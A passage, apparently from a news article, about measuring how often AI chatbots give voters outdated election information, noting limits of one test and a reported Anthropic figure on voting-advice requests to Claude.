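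Gardner's questions are the closest to real use because they came from popular searches. But people write to chatbots differently than they search, adding personal details and asking follow-up questions. The test also concentrated on close races, though ordinary use isn't necessarily easier, because a user may never ask about the fact that has changed, as in the request for mayors to sign a pledge.

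AI companies have the conversations needed to better estimate how often their assistants give users outdated information. In response to NPR, Anthropic reported that about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. That figure excludes questions about deadlines and doesn't measure the accuracy of Claude's answers. If independent graders checked the answers in a random sample of conversations, along with the search results behind them, they could estimate how often the information is outdated and which part of the product is responsible.
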